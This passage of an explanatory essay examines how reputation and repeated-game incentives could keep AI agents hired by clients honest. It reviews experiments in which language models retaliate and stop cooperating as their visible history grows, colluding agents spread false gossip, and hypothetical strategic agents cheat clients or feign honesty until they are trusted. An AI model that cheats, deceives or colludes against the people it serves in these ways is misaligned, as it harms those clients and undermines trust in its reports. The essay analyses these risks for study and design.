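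To see which side was responsible, the researchers paired a copy of each model that could see two rounds of history with a copy that could see 80. In the trust game, the copy with the longer history cooperated less in all five models. For Llama-4-Scout, it cooperated 4% of the time, compared with 32% for the copy with the shorter history. Both copies were in the same game, so the difference can't come from one having met a worse partner by chance. The public goods results were less consistent. Groups of Llama-4-Scout copies with different memory lengths cooperated about 90% of the time, more than groups where every copy had a short memory.

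### What causes the decline

To test whether long prompts were simply confusing the models in the trust game, the researchers kept 80 rounds visible but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. When only the last two rounds were real, cooperation rose from 7% to 97% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 2% to 88% for Llama-4-Scout. GPT-OSS-20B recovered less, from 3% to 36%. With 40 real rounds, most of the improvement disappeared. The prompt was equally long throughout, so the content of the history must have mattered.

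The models may have been right to react to the real history, since a sensible player would also cooperate more with a partner that appeared to have cooperated 78 times in a row. A client couldn't use invented honest jobs as a remedy, because they would protect an agent that had cheated.

As histories got longer, the models' reasoning included fewer words about cooperation, such as "trust" and "mutual", while words about threats and betrayal stayed about as common. The researchers therefore trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning about the future, taken from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in the public goods game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. It also rose from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma, where the cooperative action had a different label from the one in the training examples, so the model had learned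 more than to repeat a label.

It is less clear what the model learned. The researchers chose examples for their style of reasoning, not the action taken, but 98% of examples in that style ended in cooperation. The model may have learned to think about future rounds, or it may have learned to cooperate whatever happens. The two look alike in games between copies of the same model, but a dishonest partner could easily exploit a model that always cooperates. Similarly, a client that hired an agent regardless of its past behavior would give it no reason to be honest.

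Having the models choose without reasoning first usually reduced the decline, but it is not a reliable fix. With 80 rounds visible in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time without reasoning and 7% of the time with it. In the traveller's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated 85% of the time without reasoning and 8% with it. These are the largest gaps for each model, and some results went the other way. When 80 rounds were visible, Gemma-3-12B never contributed to the public good without reasoning but contributed 53% of the time with it. Even without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 97% to 25%.

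### Training can make the decline steeper

In October 2026, some of the same researchers then looked at where in training this behaviour appears. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of each of seven small open models. The base version had learned only to predict text. The second had also been trained on demonstrations of good answers, and the third had been trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last 40.

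Across the six games with two possible actions, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base versions, 8 points after training on demonstrations and 11 points after the further training. In all seven models, both trained versions cooperated less with the longer history, while five of the seven base versions cooperated more. Most of the change appeared after training on demonstrations, and the extra 3 points after the last stage could be due to chance differences between models.

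The base versions may be steady partly because they respond little to the game. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players pay to help each other, they helped 53–54% of the time at every benefit level tested, which is close to chance. The trained versions cooperated less but generally responded more to payoffs. When each player's return from a contributed point fell from 0.8 to 0.4, contributions dropped by about 3 points in the base versions and about 10 in the trained ones. This is partly good news, because repeated dealings can discourage cheating only if the agent responds to payoffs. But the trained versions also reacted more strongly to past defections, which is worrying.

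Testing a single decision can miss these effects. In a one-off public goods game, the versions with the most training contributed about 9 percentage points more often than those trained only on demonstrations. In repeated play with 40 visible rounds, this advantage disappeared on average, though results varied widely between models.

### Told that this is the last round

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models were cooperating for the sake of future rounds. They gave each version the same invented history, or none, and asked for a single decision. One set of instructions called this the last round. The other gave a 99% chance of another round, mentioned that future rounds would show the action, and asked the model to maximise its long-run points. A player that cooperates only for future benefit should defect in the last round and have more reason to cooperate when the game continues.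 The averages across all the versions were:

| Game | Last round | Game continues |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting use of a shared resource | 44% | 59% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 61% | 64% |
| Trust game | 74% | 75% |
| Public goods | 74% | 73% |
| Traveller's dilemma (size of claim, 0–100) | 53 | 41 |

Only the shared-resource game showed a large change in the predicted direction, where the effect grew with training, from 6 points in the base versions to 25 in the most trained versions. In the traveller's dilemma, the models made lower, less cooperative claims when they expected to continue. In the other games, the instructions made little difference on average.

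In another test, the researchers showed or hid the records of real earlier games before a public goods decision. In a last round, keeping the point always earns more than contributing it, whatever the others did earlier, so a player that cared only about its payoff would ignore the record. But showing the record lowered last-round contributions by about 16 points in versions trained on demonstrations and 12 points in those with further training. These averages are rough because the models varied widely, but they suggest that some of the retaliation is a reaction to past treatment rather than a calculation about the future.

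A model that cooperates in most last rounds may do honest work for a client even when it no longer has an incentive to. But the threat of losing future work may also have little effect on it, and a model acting as the client may keep refusing an agent after refusing no longer serves a purpose.

### Forgiveness and retaliation need different remedies

Consumers in Pei's model punish too little when they see a long record. They learn little about today's purchase from a single lapse in that record, so they rationally overlook it and the seller can lapse regularly. This leads to agents that cheat regularly and keep getting work. The language models, by contrast, punish too much. They keep defecting in response to old defections, and both sides lose the benefits of cooperation long after either has a reason to withhold it. This leaves agents without work even though they would have been honest.

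A shorter visible history can help both when clients are too lenient and when they won't forgive, but a platform needs to know which problem it has. If clients are too lenient, automatic suspensions can replace their judgement. If the clients are language models that won't forgive, suspensions should have an end date, after which the client should no longer see the old incident.

Storing less history is harder to justify. When checks are unreliable, telling an honest agent from a cheat can take many jobs. The checker that flagged 15% of cheats and 10% of honest jobs deterred cheating only when the client judged 20 jobs together, and a two-job record would be too short for that. A platform can avoid the conflict by keeping the full log for its own checks and showing clients only recent jobs or a summary. *The Memory Curse* proposes summaries and selective forgetting as subjects for future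 research, so how well they would work with language models is still unknown.

It is also uncertain how much of this applies to the strongest models. COOPSHIFT used models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The largest model in *The Memory Curse* had 120 billion, and all seven models it tested are well behind today's leading systems. Size alone didn't keep models cooperating. With 80 rounds visible in the public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 5%. However, several of the stronger models mentioned past defections in most of their reasoning and still cooperated, which suggests that a capable enough model can notice a bad history without falling into repeated defection.

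The games also differ from ordinary work. Both players could defect, so retaliation by one could provoke the other, whereas the client in the hiring game can only refuse to hire. An agent at work might also have notes or a rating instead of a list of 80 moves.

Evidence on stronger models often comes from much shorter games. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes conflict games of at most ten periods between agents built on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini. With ten rounds visible, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma had already collapsed, but GPT-OSS-120B still cooperated 58% of the time in the trust game and fell to 7% only with 80 rounds visible. A ten-period test could miss a decline like that. *CoopEval* also varied how much history its agents could see, but a client planning to give an agent a long memory would still need to test it over a comparable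 number of rounds, with some bad jobs in the record.

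## Make sure a bad record follows the agent

So far, one client has hired the same agent round after round. Many AI agents will instead work for a stream of clients, most of whom they never meet again. A cheated client can refuse to rehire the agent, but it probably wouldn't have rehired it anyway. If no other client finds out, the agent can cheat each one in turn and earn 5 a round. Clients that expect this won't hire it in the first place.

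An agent can again do better by being honest if new clients respond to how it treated earlier ones. Suppose a new client arrives each round and can see whether the agent has ever cheated. If every client refuses to hire an agent that has cheated, the threshold is still δ = 1/2, because the agent loses the same future work whether one client refuses it repeatedly or many clients refuse it once each.

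### Punishment by strangers

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extends the folk theorem to players who keep changing partners. In one version, every player carries a label that its current partner can see. A player that cheats gets a bad label, so partners who have never met it know to punish it. A player that fails to punish also gets a bad label, which gives strangers a reason to punish even when doing so lowers their immediate payoff.

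Kandori also gave an example in which a community cooperates even though each player knows only its own experience. Suppose the construction firms from the prisoner's dilemma belong to a large industry, and each firm bids against a random, unidentified rival every round. Under what game theorists call a contagion strategy, a firm bids high until a rival undercuts it, and from then on bids low against everyone. A firm that undercuts one rival turns it into a low bidder, which then undercuts its next rival, and low bidding spreads until it reaches the firm that started it.

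In a large population, the punishment is slow to arrive. The number of low bidders roughly doubles each round at first, so they make up most of an industry of 1,000 firms after about ten rounds and most of one with a million firms after about twenty. For any fixed δ, there is a population so large that the punishment comes too late to deter anyone.

Contagion has two other weaknesses. A patient firm that has just lost to a low bid may prefer to keep bidding high for a while to slow the collapse, and one mistaken bid eventually ends cooperation for everybody. Ellison showed in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) that milder versions of the strategy avoid both problems. In one version, a public random signal occasionally prompts all the firms to start cooperating again, so cooperation survives a small amount of noise.

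In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of this research, Wolitzky (2022) argues that such results are probably too optimistic. Ellison's version tolerates errors if they become rare while the population stays the same size, but not if a growing population keeps making the same number of them. Players who always defect do even more damage. Wolitzky and Sugaya proved that if each player has a small, independent chance of being one, average payoffs in a large enough anonymous population fall close to what players get when everyone defects, however patient they are. There are already so many constant defectors that one more barely changes what anyone sees, so an ordinary player loses almost nothing by joining them.

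Recognising one's partners doesn't help much if the same pair rarely meets. In a population of 10,000, a player meets any particular partner about once in 10,000 rounds, and at δ = 0.99 a punishment that far off is practically no deterrent.

Contagion works particularly badly in the hiring game. A client that has just been cheated by one agent has little reason to think that other agents cheat, so its best choice in the next round is to hire again. Refusing to hire benefits a client only if the agent would probably have cheated, whereas a firm gains from bidding low whatever its rival does. Wolitzky describes a construction that overcomes this, but it needs a long opening phase in which nobody reacts to cheating. Clients would do better with information about the particular agent they might hire.

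### What the record has to contain

A first-order record lists only what the agent itself did. In the hiring game, such a record can be enough, because refusing an agent with a ruined record is already the client's best choice, and nobody holds the refusal against the client.

Agents that deal with each other as equals may need more than a record of each other's past actions. Suppose the firms can now see each other's past bids, but not what the rival bid in each case. Bidding low gains a firm 2 if its rival bids high, and 1 if its rival bids low. To keep firms cooperating, a low bid on the record must cost at least 2 in future business. But a firm can punish a cheat only by bidding low itself, and its record then looks as bad as if it had undercut an honest rival. Punishing would gain the firm 1 and lose it at least 2, so cheating goes unpunished.

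Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) prove in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* that first-order records can't support cooperation in a strict equilibrium, where every player would lose by changing its action, when defecting gains a player more against a cooperator than against a defector. They also prove that these records can't support cooperation if players can erase them.

A second-order record also shows what the other side did. The firms could then use a rule that keeps a firm in good standing as long as both sides bid high or both bid low in each of its past dealings. Two firms in good standing bid high, and if either is in bad standing, both bid low. Under this rule, a firm can punish a cheat without losing its own good standing. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that when records can reflect both players'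 actions, a population can sustain any action that gives players more than their guaranteed minimum. It can sustain fewer actions when records reflect only a player's own actions.

The same difficulty would arise for an agent that stops work because its client has refused to pay. If the record shows that the job was unfinished but not why, the agent looks like one that quit without cause, so it has a reason to keep working for clients that cheat.

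### Getting the word out

Somebody also has to report the cheating. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tested whether gossip among language-model agents could do this. Nine agents played 36 rounds, one for each possible pair, so no two agents met twice. In each round one agent could pay 1 to give the other 5. The recipient then posted a message that all nine could read, choosing a tone from praise to harsh criticism. Each agent was told to maximise its own long-run payoff, with a δ of 0.99. Helping can be an equilibrium here if δ is at least 1/5, the cost divided by the benefit.

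The researchers ran each setting five times with each of eight models. These are the average shares of decisions in which agents helped:

| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
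| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

Most of the models helped when gossip made helping worthwhile and stopped when the game had a known end, as backward induction predicts. GPT-4o Mini, and to a lesser extent Llama 4 Maverick, kept helping when it was no longer worthwhile. These results are more favourable to reputation than CoopEval's.

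Each agent made only four decisions about helping, so the log stayed short. The experiments in *The Memory Curse* suggest that the results could differ over hundreds of rounds. The instructions also said that other agents would read about each choice and might treat the agent accordingly, which an agent in an ordinary job might have to work out for itself. In a prisoner's dilemma with five agents, ten rounds and gossip, Llama 4 Maverick reached only 17% cooperation, while DeepSeek's reasoning version again reached 100%.

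Some of the gossip was false. One agent praised a player that had just refused to help, and another condemned a player that had helped. The researchers also added two colluders that never helped, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders, because they checked the messages against their own experience. Replacing the messages with just a 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents shared a convention for what the digits meant. Several models did worse even with the convention.

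In the equilibrium the researchers describe, a recipient's payoff doesn't depend on what it reports, so it has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. Real reporters often have something at stake. Wolitzky cites evidence that eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 retaliated against buyers who rated them badly, which would have made buyers reluctant to complain. In 2008 eBay changed its system so that only sellers received ratings.

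An intermediary can also block or falsify reports. Suppose client A can reach client C only through B. If B cheats A, C will hear only what B passes on, and B could also invent complaints about A. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who see only their neighbours' actions and can send messages only to those neighbours. A folk theorem holds for every game of this kind only if the network stays connected when any single player is removed. In a network of three or more, this means that any two players have two routes between them with no intermediary in common. A marketplace that carries every review is in B's position. If its operator also takes a cut of the agent's fees, clients need another way to share reports.

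### What a new name should cost

Even a perfect record of an agent's behavior won't deter cheating if the agent can abandon it. If a new name is free and clients trust newcomers, an agent can cheat every round under a different name. At δ = 0.9, cheating this way earns it 50, compared with 30 for honest work. To protect themselves, clients would have to stop hiring newcomers, including the honest ones.

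Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem for online communities. Their solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have a record. In their example, strangers traded playing cards by post, and the person without a reputation had to send a card first.

Suppose the agent has to pay a fee F for each new name. Cheating gains it 2 today and costs it F next round, so it stays honest if 0.9F ≥ 2, or F ≥ 2.22. The fee must also be below 20, because an honest agent expects to earn only 20 more by joining the market than by staying out. If clients catch only half of all cheats, the minimum fee doubles to 4.44.

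Clients could also make each newcomer wait without work, or do n unpaid trial jobs that earn it nothing. If they catch every cheat, these are the smallest hurdles that deter cheating at δ = 0.9:

| Hurdle for a new name | Smallest that works | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Waiting without work | 2 rounds | 3.8 |
| Unpaid trial jobs | 1 job | 3 |

One unpaid job is enough because an agent that cheats and starts again can expect 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3, just under the 30 from staying honest. More unpaid jobs aren't always better. Suppose faking one saves the agent 2 in effort. With four unpaid jobs, an honest start is worth 19.7, but faking the first job under one name after another is worth 20, so the newcomer would never reach paid work.

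An operator can also get around waiting periods by running several at once. It could register ten names today, work under one and have the other nine ready when it needs them. Waiting also prevents work that would have benefited both sides, whereas an unpaid job transfers value to the client. Friedman and Resnick likewise find that transfers from newcomers to established players waste the least.

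They prove that no equilibrium can do much better than paying dues when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Without mistakes, players could trust newcomers except after a round in which someone had cheated, but in a large population someone makes a mistake almost every round. If full cooperation is worth 1 a round and players last ten rounds on average, the highest average they can sustain is about 0.95. For players that last only four rounds it is 0.86, so the loss would be greater for agents whose developers replace them often.

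A fee big enough to deter some players may keep others out. In the hiring game, an honest agent that wants only one job gains 2 from it, so it wouldn't pay a fee of 2.22. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which wealthy players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones do. A fee has to be over 100 to deter the wealthy players, but a poor player earns only 10 in an average lifetime.

### Copies, fleets and replaced models

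A bad record deters cheating only if it harms whoever decides whether to cheat. A person has one body and usually one career, so it is fairly clear whom their record should follow. This is less clear for an AI agent, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once, start a fresh instance for each job, or replace the model and keep the name.

Suppose a developer runs 100 copies at δ = 0.9, each with its own client, and clients catch only 1% of cheats. If every copy has its own record, a copy that cheats gains 2 and loses 0.18 on average, so they all cheat. Now suppose they share one record, and all 100 clients leave if any of them catches a cheat. If every copy cheats in the same round, together they gain 200, but there is a 63% chance that at least one client notices and they lose 1,800, so they do better not to cheat.

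Sharing a record helps here because the checks are unreliable. If clients caught every cheat, sharing wouldn't lower the patience required. Wolitzky explains this with a theorem by Bernheim and Whinston about firms that compete in several identical markets. A firm that cheats will cheat in all of them at once, so the gain and the loss grow in proportion. Sharing does help when the agent would gain more from cheating some clients than others. The agent loses 18 when it loses a client, so it would cheat one to gain 30. If it also had a client it could cheat for only 2, and would lose both after any cheat, it would lose 36 to gain at most 32, so it would cheat neither.

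A shared record also spreads the harm from false alarms. If a check wrongly flags one honest job in a thousand, it will flag at least one of the 100 copies in about 10% of rounds. Clients that left at the first flag would abandon the whole fleet after about ten rounds, so they would need to wait for several flags or a second review.

All of this assumes that whoever decides whether to defect counts the losses to every copy. A new instance whose goals end with its current job has no incentive to protect the other 99 copies or its own reputation next month. Its developer probably cares about both, so a shared record gives the developer a reason to test the model and withdraw it if it cheats.

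Replacing the model behind a name causes the opposite problem, because the new model inherits a record it didn't earn. Clients could ask for the record to show which model did each job. Wiping the record at every update would go too far, because nobody would then lose by letting the old model cheat in its last weeks. Friedman and Resnick mention an economic model by Tadelis in which players who can privately sell their names when they leave have a reason to behave until the end. A developer that passes a name on to its next model has a similar reason to keep the current one from cheating.

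### Identifiers for agents

The public agent registries proposed in ERC-8004 would make a record easier to find, but they can't stop an operator from registering again unless registration is expensive or someone checks who is behind it. eBay had the same problem long ago. It made feedback follow members who changed their names, but anyone could sign up again with a new email address.

Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which would solve this without revealing who anyone is. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one identifier for each community, and standard encryption can keep the link to the person secret. People could still come back under an ordinary name, but others would know they had chosen not to use their irreplaceable identifier.

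The scheme depends on being able to count people. There is no natural way to count AI agents, so an identifier of this kind would have to go to the person or company responsible for them. A company can get a new identifier by setting up another company, and the cost of doing so becomes the entry fee F. If F is less than an agent can gain by cheating, a bad record still won't deter it. Clients also couldn't tell from the identifier which model did the work, so they would need separate evidence for that.

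### When one model advises many clients

Sometimes an AI system only gives advice, and its clients are the ones who act. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats the advising models as the players. Each model has a known share of the clients and tries to maximise its clients' total payoff. Clients meet at random, follow the advice, and don't know which model advised the other side.

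When one model advises many clients, the prisoner's dilemma changes even in a single round. In one example, two clients lose 2 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 5. A model that advises 90% of the clients mostly plays against itself, so it advises them all to cooperate. The model with the other 10% advises its clients to defect. The big model's clients lose 2.3 on average, while the small model's clients lose 0.4.

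For repeated play, Shaki and colleagues prove an approximate folk theorem for these models, approximate because a model might still gain a tiny amount by deviating. It is hard to work out which model to punish. Suppose three models each have clients in every role, and 1% too many clients in one role depart from the agreed plan. Everyone can see that a model deviated, but it could have been any of the three.

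The proof solves this by putting the models under review one at a time. At random moments, the model under review runs a test by giving all its clients in each role the same instruction. The others know how many clients it has, and so how large a change it could cause alone. If a change is larger than that, another model must have deviated too, so they clear this one and review the next. A model that often deviates while another is under review will eventually do so during a test and be exposed in this way. When its own turn comes, it can't be cleared, and if unexpected changes happen more often than the tests would explain, the others punish it for a fixed number of rounds.

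This takes a lot of cooperation to set up. The models must know each other's market shares, at least as probabilities, and agree on the plan, the tests and the punishments. Clients must follow the advice they are given and stay with the same provider. Shaki and colleagues present this as a possible future and don't claim that current models behave this way. Their work shows that agents can sometimes trace a deviation to its source even when individual actions are anonymous, if they know enough about how many clients each model advises.

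## Decide what a good record proves

Suppose an agent's record is complete, accurate and attached to the right model, and it shows fifty jobs with no cheating. The client still has to decide whether the agent might be one that never cheats, or might have been honest because honesty served its interests in each of those jobs.

Economists use "reputation" in two ways, as Mailath and Samuelson explain in *Reputations in Repeated Games* (2013). In one, it only describes an equilibrium such as grim trigger, in which clients hire the agent until it cheats. In the other, clients don't know whether the agent is a commitment type, which acts honestly whatever its incentives, or a strategic type, which is honest only when honesty benefits it. The agent's reputation is the probability they assign to the commitment type, and they revise it as they see more of its work. A program with no means of cheating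 could be a commitment type, even without good motives.

### A small doubt in a game with a known end

When everyone knows which job is the last, backward induction implies that nobody hires the agent. A slight doubt about the agent's type is enough to change that prediction. Suppose the agent will be available for exactly 100 jobs, each for a different client who can see the whole record. The agent doesn't discount future payoffs, and clients initially see a 1% chance that it is a commitment type.

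A strategic agent cheats in the last job. The client therefore hires only if it believes the agent has at least a 1/3 chance of being the commitment type, since that is the lowest chance of honest work that makes hiring worthwhile.

Now take the second-to-last job, and suppose the belief is below 1/3. A strategic agent can't be certain to work honestly here, because honest work would then tell the last client nothing, the last client would refuse, and the agent would have given up 2 for no benefit. It can't be certain to cheat either, because an honest job would then prove that the agent was a commitment type, and it would be worth working honestly to get that proof. So it cheats with some probability, just often enough that an honest job raises the belief to exactly 1/3. (The last client then hires half the time, which leaves the agent indifferent between honesty and cheating.)

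By Bayes' rule, the client's belief after an honest job is its old belief divided by the chance of honest work. The client hires if that chance is at least 1/3, and when it is exactly 1/3, an honest job triples the belief. With two jobs left, the client therefore needs a belief of only 1/9, which an honest job raises to the 1/3 needed for the last job. It needs 1/27 with three jobs left, 1/81 with four and 1/243 with five.

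A belief of 1% lies between 1/81 and 1/243. Clients therefore hire the agent for each of the first 95 jobs, and a strategic agent does all of them honestly. On the 96th job, it cheats with about 19% probability, and cooperation soon breaks down. If the agent had 1,000 jobs, it would be honest in the first 995.

The same reasoning resolves the chain store paradox. Wolitzky's lecture slides, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024), show that if there is any chance the chain always fights, competitors stay out until a fixed number of towns remain, however many there were at the start.

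In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues proved a related result for two players who can both defect. One player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat. If the other is strategic, it has reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because defecting on a partner that has just cooperated would reveal that it is strategic, and both would then defect until the end. With enough rounds left, the cooperation it would lose is worth more than the gain from defecting. The number of rounds in which either player defects therefore has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game.

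The proven upper limit on rounds of defection can be high. For the two construction firms and a 1% chance of tit-for-tat, the formula rules out low bids only while more than 603 rounds remain, and only in equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both firms. The true limit is probably much lower. In an example from Kreps and colleagues, the formula allows ten rounds of defection even when one player is certain to play tit-for-tat, although defection should then occur only in the last round.

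Even if the partner knows that the player is strategic, the player still imitates tit-for-tat as long as it isn't sure that the partner knows. The player hopes to deceive its partner, and the partner acts as if deceived because it benefits too.

It matters which types people consider possible. In the chain store game, for example, a small chance that the chain always accepts rivals changes nothing. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested Kreps and colleagues' model in experiments with people and found that it predicted behaviour well.

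### How honest work wins over doubtful clients

With no known last round, the folk theorem allows anything from constant honest work to no hiring at all. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) showed that a small chance that the agent is the right commitment type can rule out the outcomes that are bad for a patient agent.

Their argument holds only if clients can see how the agent behaves even when they turn it down. Suppose the agent prepares a test report every round before it knows whether that round's client will buy the report, and anyone can check afterwards whether the agent ran the tests. The payoffs are the same as in the hiring game, and clients again start at 1%.

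A client refuses to hire only if it puts the chance of honest work at 1/3 or less. If the agent then turns out to have been honest, the next client divides its belief in the commitment type by that chance, so the belief at least triples. Starting from 1%, four refusals raise the belief to at least 3%, 9%, 27% and then 81%, at which point every client hires. Honest work between refusals never lowers the belief, so an agent that is always honest is refused at most four times, whenever the refusals come.

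At worst, the four refusals come first, and the agent earns 1 instead of 3 in each of those rounds. Its average payoff is then 3 − 2(1 − δ⁴), which is 2.31 at δ = 0.9 and 2.92 at δ = 0.99. A strategic agent could get this much by always being honest, so it gets at least this much in every equilibrium. If buyers started with a belief of one in a million, they would refuse at most 12 times. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016) gives a version in which buyers need 50% confidence to buy, so each honest round that follows a refusal at least doubles the belief.

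The agent has to be patient, because at δ = 0.5 the guarantee is 1.125, barely more than it would earn with no work. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that the argument also requires enough rounds to build the reputation, which is unrealistic in many settings.

The guarantee is for clients who each hire once. A single client that plans to deal with the agent for years may also suspect, as Wolitzky describes, that the agent will be honest only until the client starts to rely on it and will then betray the client. Good conduct beforehand can't rule this out, because an agent with that plan would behave just as well.

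The argument shows only that clients come to expect honest work, not that they come to believe the agent is the commitment type. If they think a strategic agent would be honest too, they hire from the first round, and the probability they assign to the commitment type can stay at 1% forever.

### When refusing means learning nothing

In the ordinary hiring game, an agent that nobody hires cannot show how it would have behaved, so each refusal leaves the belief at 1%. Mailath and Samuelson describe the same problem in a game where a customer first decides whether to buy and the firm then decides how hard to work. Even if the firm might be a commitment type, the game has an equilibrium in which nobody ever buys.

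This could happen to the agent if everyone expects a strategic agent to cheat its first client and work honestly for all later ones, who will overlook the first cheat but not a second. The first client's expected payoff from hiring is 0.03, since it gets 3 only if the agent is a commitment type, so it refuses and gets 1. Every later client is then in the same position, so no client hires the agent or learns how it would behave. The expectation is also correct when δ is at least 1/2, because a strategic agent that got a first job would get 5 by cheating and still keep its future business.

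This can't happen in the 100-job game. Once an agent cheats, clients know it is strategic. A client in the last round never hires an agent it knows to be strategic, so by backward induction, no client in an earlier round does either.

An agent stuck like this can do some work in public, such as testing open-source software, so clients can see how it behaves without hiring it. A platform could also require trial jobs.

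Learning can also be too slow to help. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020) studies buyers who see what all earlier buyers chose but only the seller's last few actions. In some equilibria, buyers learn about the seller so slowly that even a patient seller earns no more than in the worst equilibrium of a single round. Patience makes this worse, because a very patient seller will supply high quality even if that only slightly raises the chance of winning the next buyer's trust. Buyers' choices can then depend very little on what the seller did, so later buyers learn little from those choices.

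Letting buyers see a few more of the seller's actions doesn't remove these equilibria. Pei finds that a regulator could do better by inspecting a small random share of the products now on sale and certifying the good ones, as long as bad products can never get the certificate. Announcing only the bad products it found wouldn't work.

### Good reputations that wear out

A reputation built under unreliable checks may not last. Suppose clients are 99% sure that an agent is a commitment type and think a strategic agent would cheat on every job. Their checker flags 50% of cheats and 5% of honest jobs. One flag lowers their belief only to 91%, so they think it was probably a false alarm and keep hiring the agent. A strategic agent with this reputation can therefore cheat occasionally and lose almost nothing.

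But the flags accumulate, and *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proves that in every equilibrium clients eventually become practically certain that a strategic agent is strategic. The result assumes that every signal is possible whatever the agent does, that enough signals will reveal how it behaves, and that honest work is not an equilibrium when the game is played only once. A reputation can last when clients see everything the agent does, because cheating even once would expose the agent.

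This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee, which is about the agent's discounted average payoff from the start. At δ = 0.9, rounds after the first 50 carry only about 0.5% of the weight in that average. The agent can therefore do well overall even if its reputation eventually becomes worthless, but the guarantee doesn't protect clients who arrive late.

Reputations last longer if the agent's type might change. Wolitzky cites work by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson in which a new type has a small chance of replacing the old one each round. Clients then never become so sure of the agent that they ignore bad signs, so it always has something to lose. Mailath and Samuelson call it seemingly paradoxical that a firm can benefit when its customers constantly fear it might "go bad". Regular model updates could keep an AI agent's clients wary in the same way, although they also shorten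 the agent's horizon. Short memories can also make reputations last longer.

Clients also need to know what honest work looks like in the record. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) shows that a small mistake about this can wipe out the benefit of a reputation. Suppose a firm's product turns out well 90% of the time with high effort and 50% of the time without it. With Vong's payoffs, a patient firm that customers know to be strategic can average at most 1.75. A small chance that it is a commitment type raises this to almost 2. But if customers wrongly think a commitment type would succeed 91% of the time, the limit falls back to 1.75.

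The firm cannot achieve a 91% success rate, whatever it does. After a long run at 90%, customers conclude that it is a strategic firm that happens to be working hard, and they stop giving it the benefit of the doubt. Clients might reason the same way about an AI agent if they expect a truly honest one to make slightly fewer mistakes than any agent can.

### When a good agent fears looking bad

Concern for reputation can also make an agent do worse work. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a model by Ely and Välimäki in which motorists take their cars to a mechanic without knowing which repair the cars need. Half the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine. A good mechanic wants to make the right repair, and a bad one always replaces the engine. Motorists can see which repairs the mechanic made for earlier customers but not which repairs those cars needed.

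Suppose a motorist and a good mechanic each gain 1 from the right repair and lose 2 from the wrong one. Suppose also that motorists would avoid a mechanic who had replaced 100 engines in a row. A good mechanic who has replaced 99 in a row now gets a car that needs a new engine. If he replaces it, he gains 1 and never works again. If he does a useless tune-up, he loses 2 but proves that he isn't the bad type, and can gain 1 from every later customer. He prefers the useless tune-up if his discount factor δ is at least 3/4.

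Motorists can foresee this. Hiring a mechanic who will do a tune-up whatever the car needs is worth −0.5 to them on average, so they stay away after 99 engines. The same problem then arises at the 99th engine, so they stay away after 98, and so on back to the first. If we assume that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, a patient mechanic never gets any work, however small the chance that he is bad. Without that assumption he may get some work, but his average payoff still falls to zero as δ approaches 1.

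An AI agent that reviews code could face the same problem. If clients suspect some agents of recommending expensive rewrites to get more work, an honest agent might recommend a quick patch that it knows won't hold.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine looked for other games with this property in *When is Reputation Bad?*. In these games, clients must be free not to hire, and every action that would make them want to hire must have some chance of looking like the work of a bad type. Adding commitment types that always make the right repair helps only if they are common enough. With the payoffs above, motorists always hire if the chance of such a type is over 1/3. If both the bad type and this honest type are rare, the honest type has to be far more common than the bad one. A record that let later motorists check that the car had needed a new engine might avoid the problem altogether, because replacing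 the engine would no longer look suspicious.

### When every type has a price

Commitment types are a convenient assumption, but perhaps every agent gains something by cheating and agents differ only in how much. Pei (2020) studies such a seller in *Trust and Betrayals*. Buyers see everything the seller has done but don't know how much honest work costs it.

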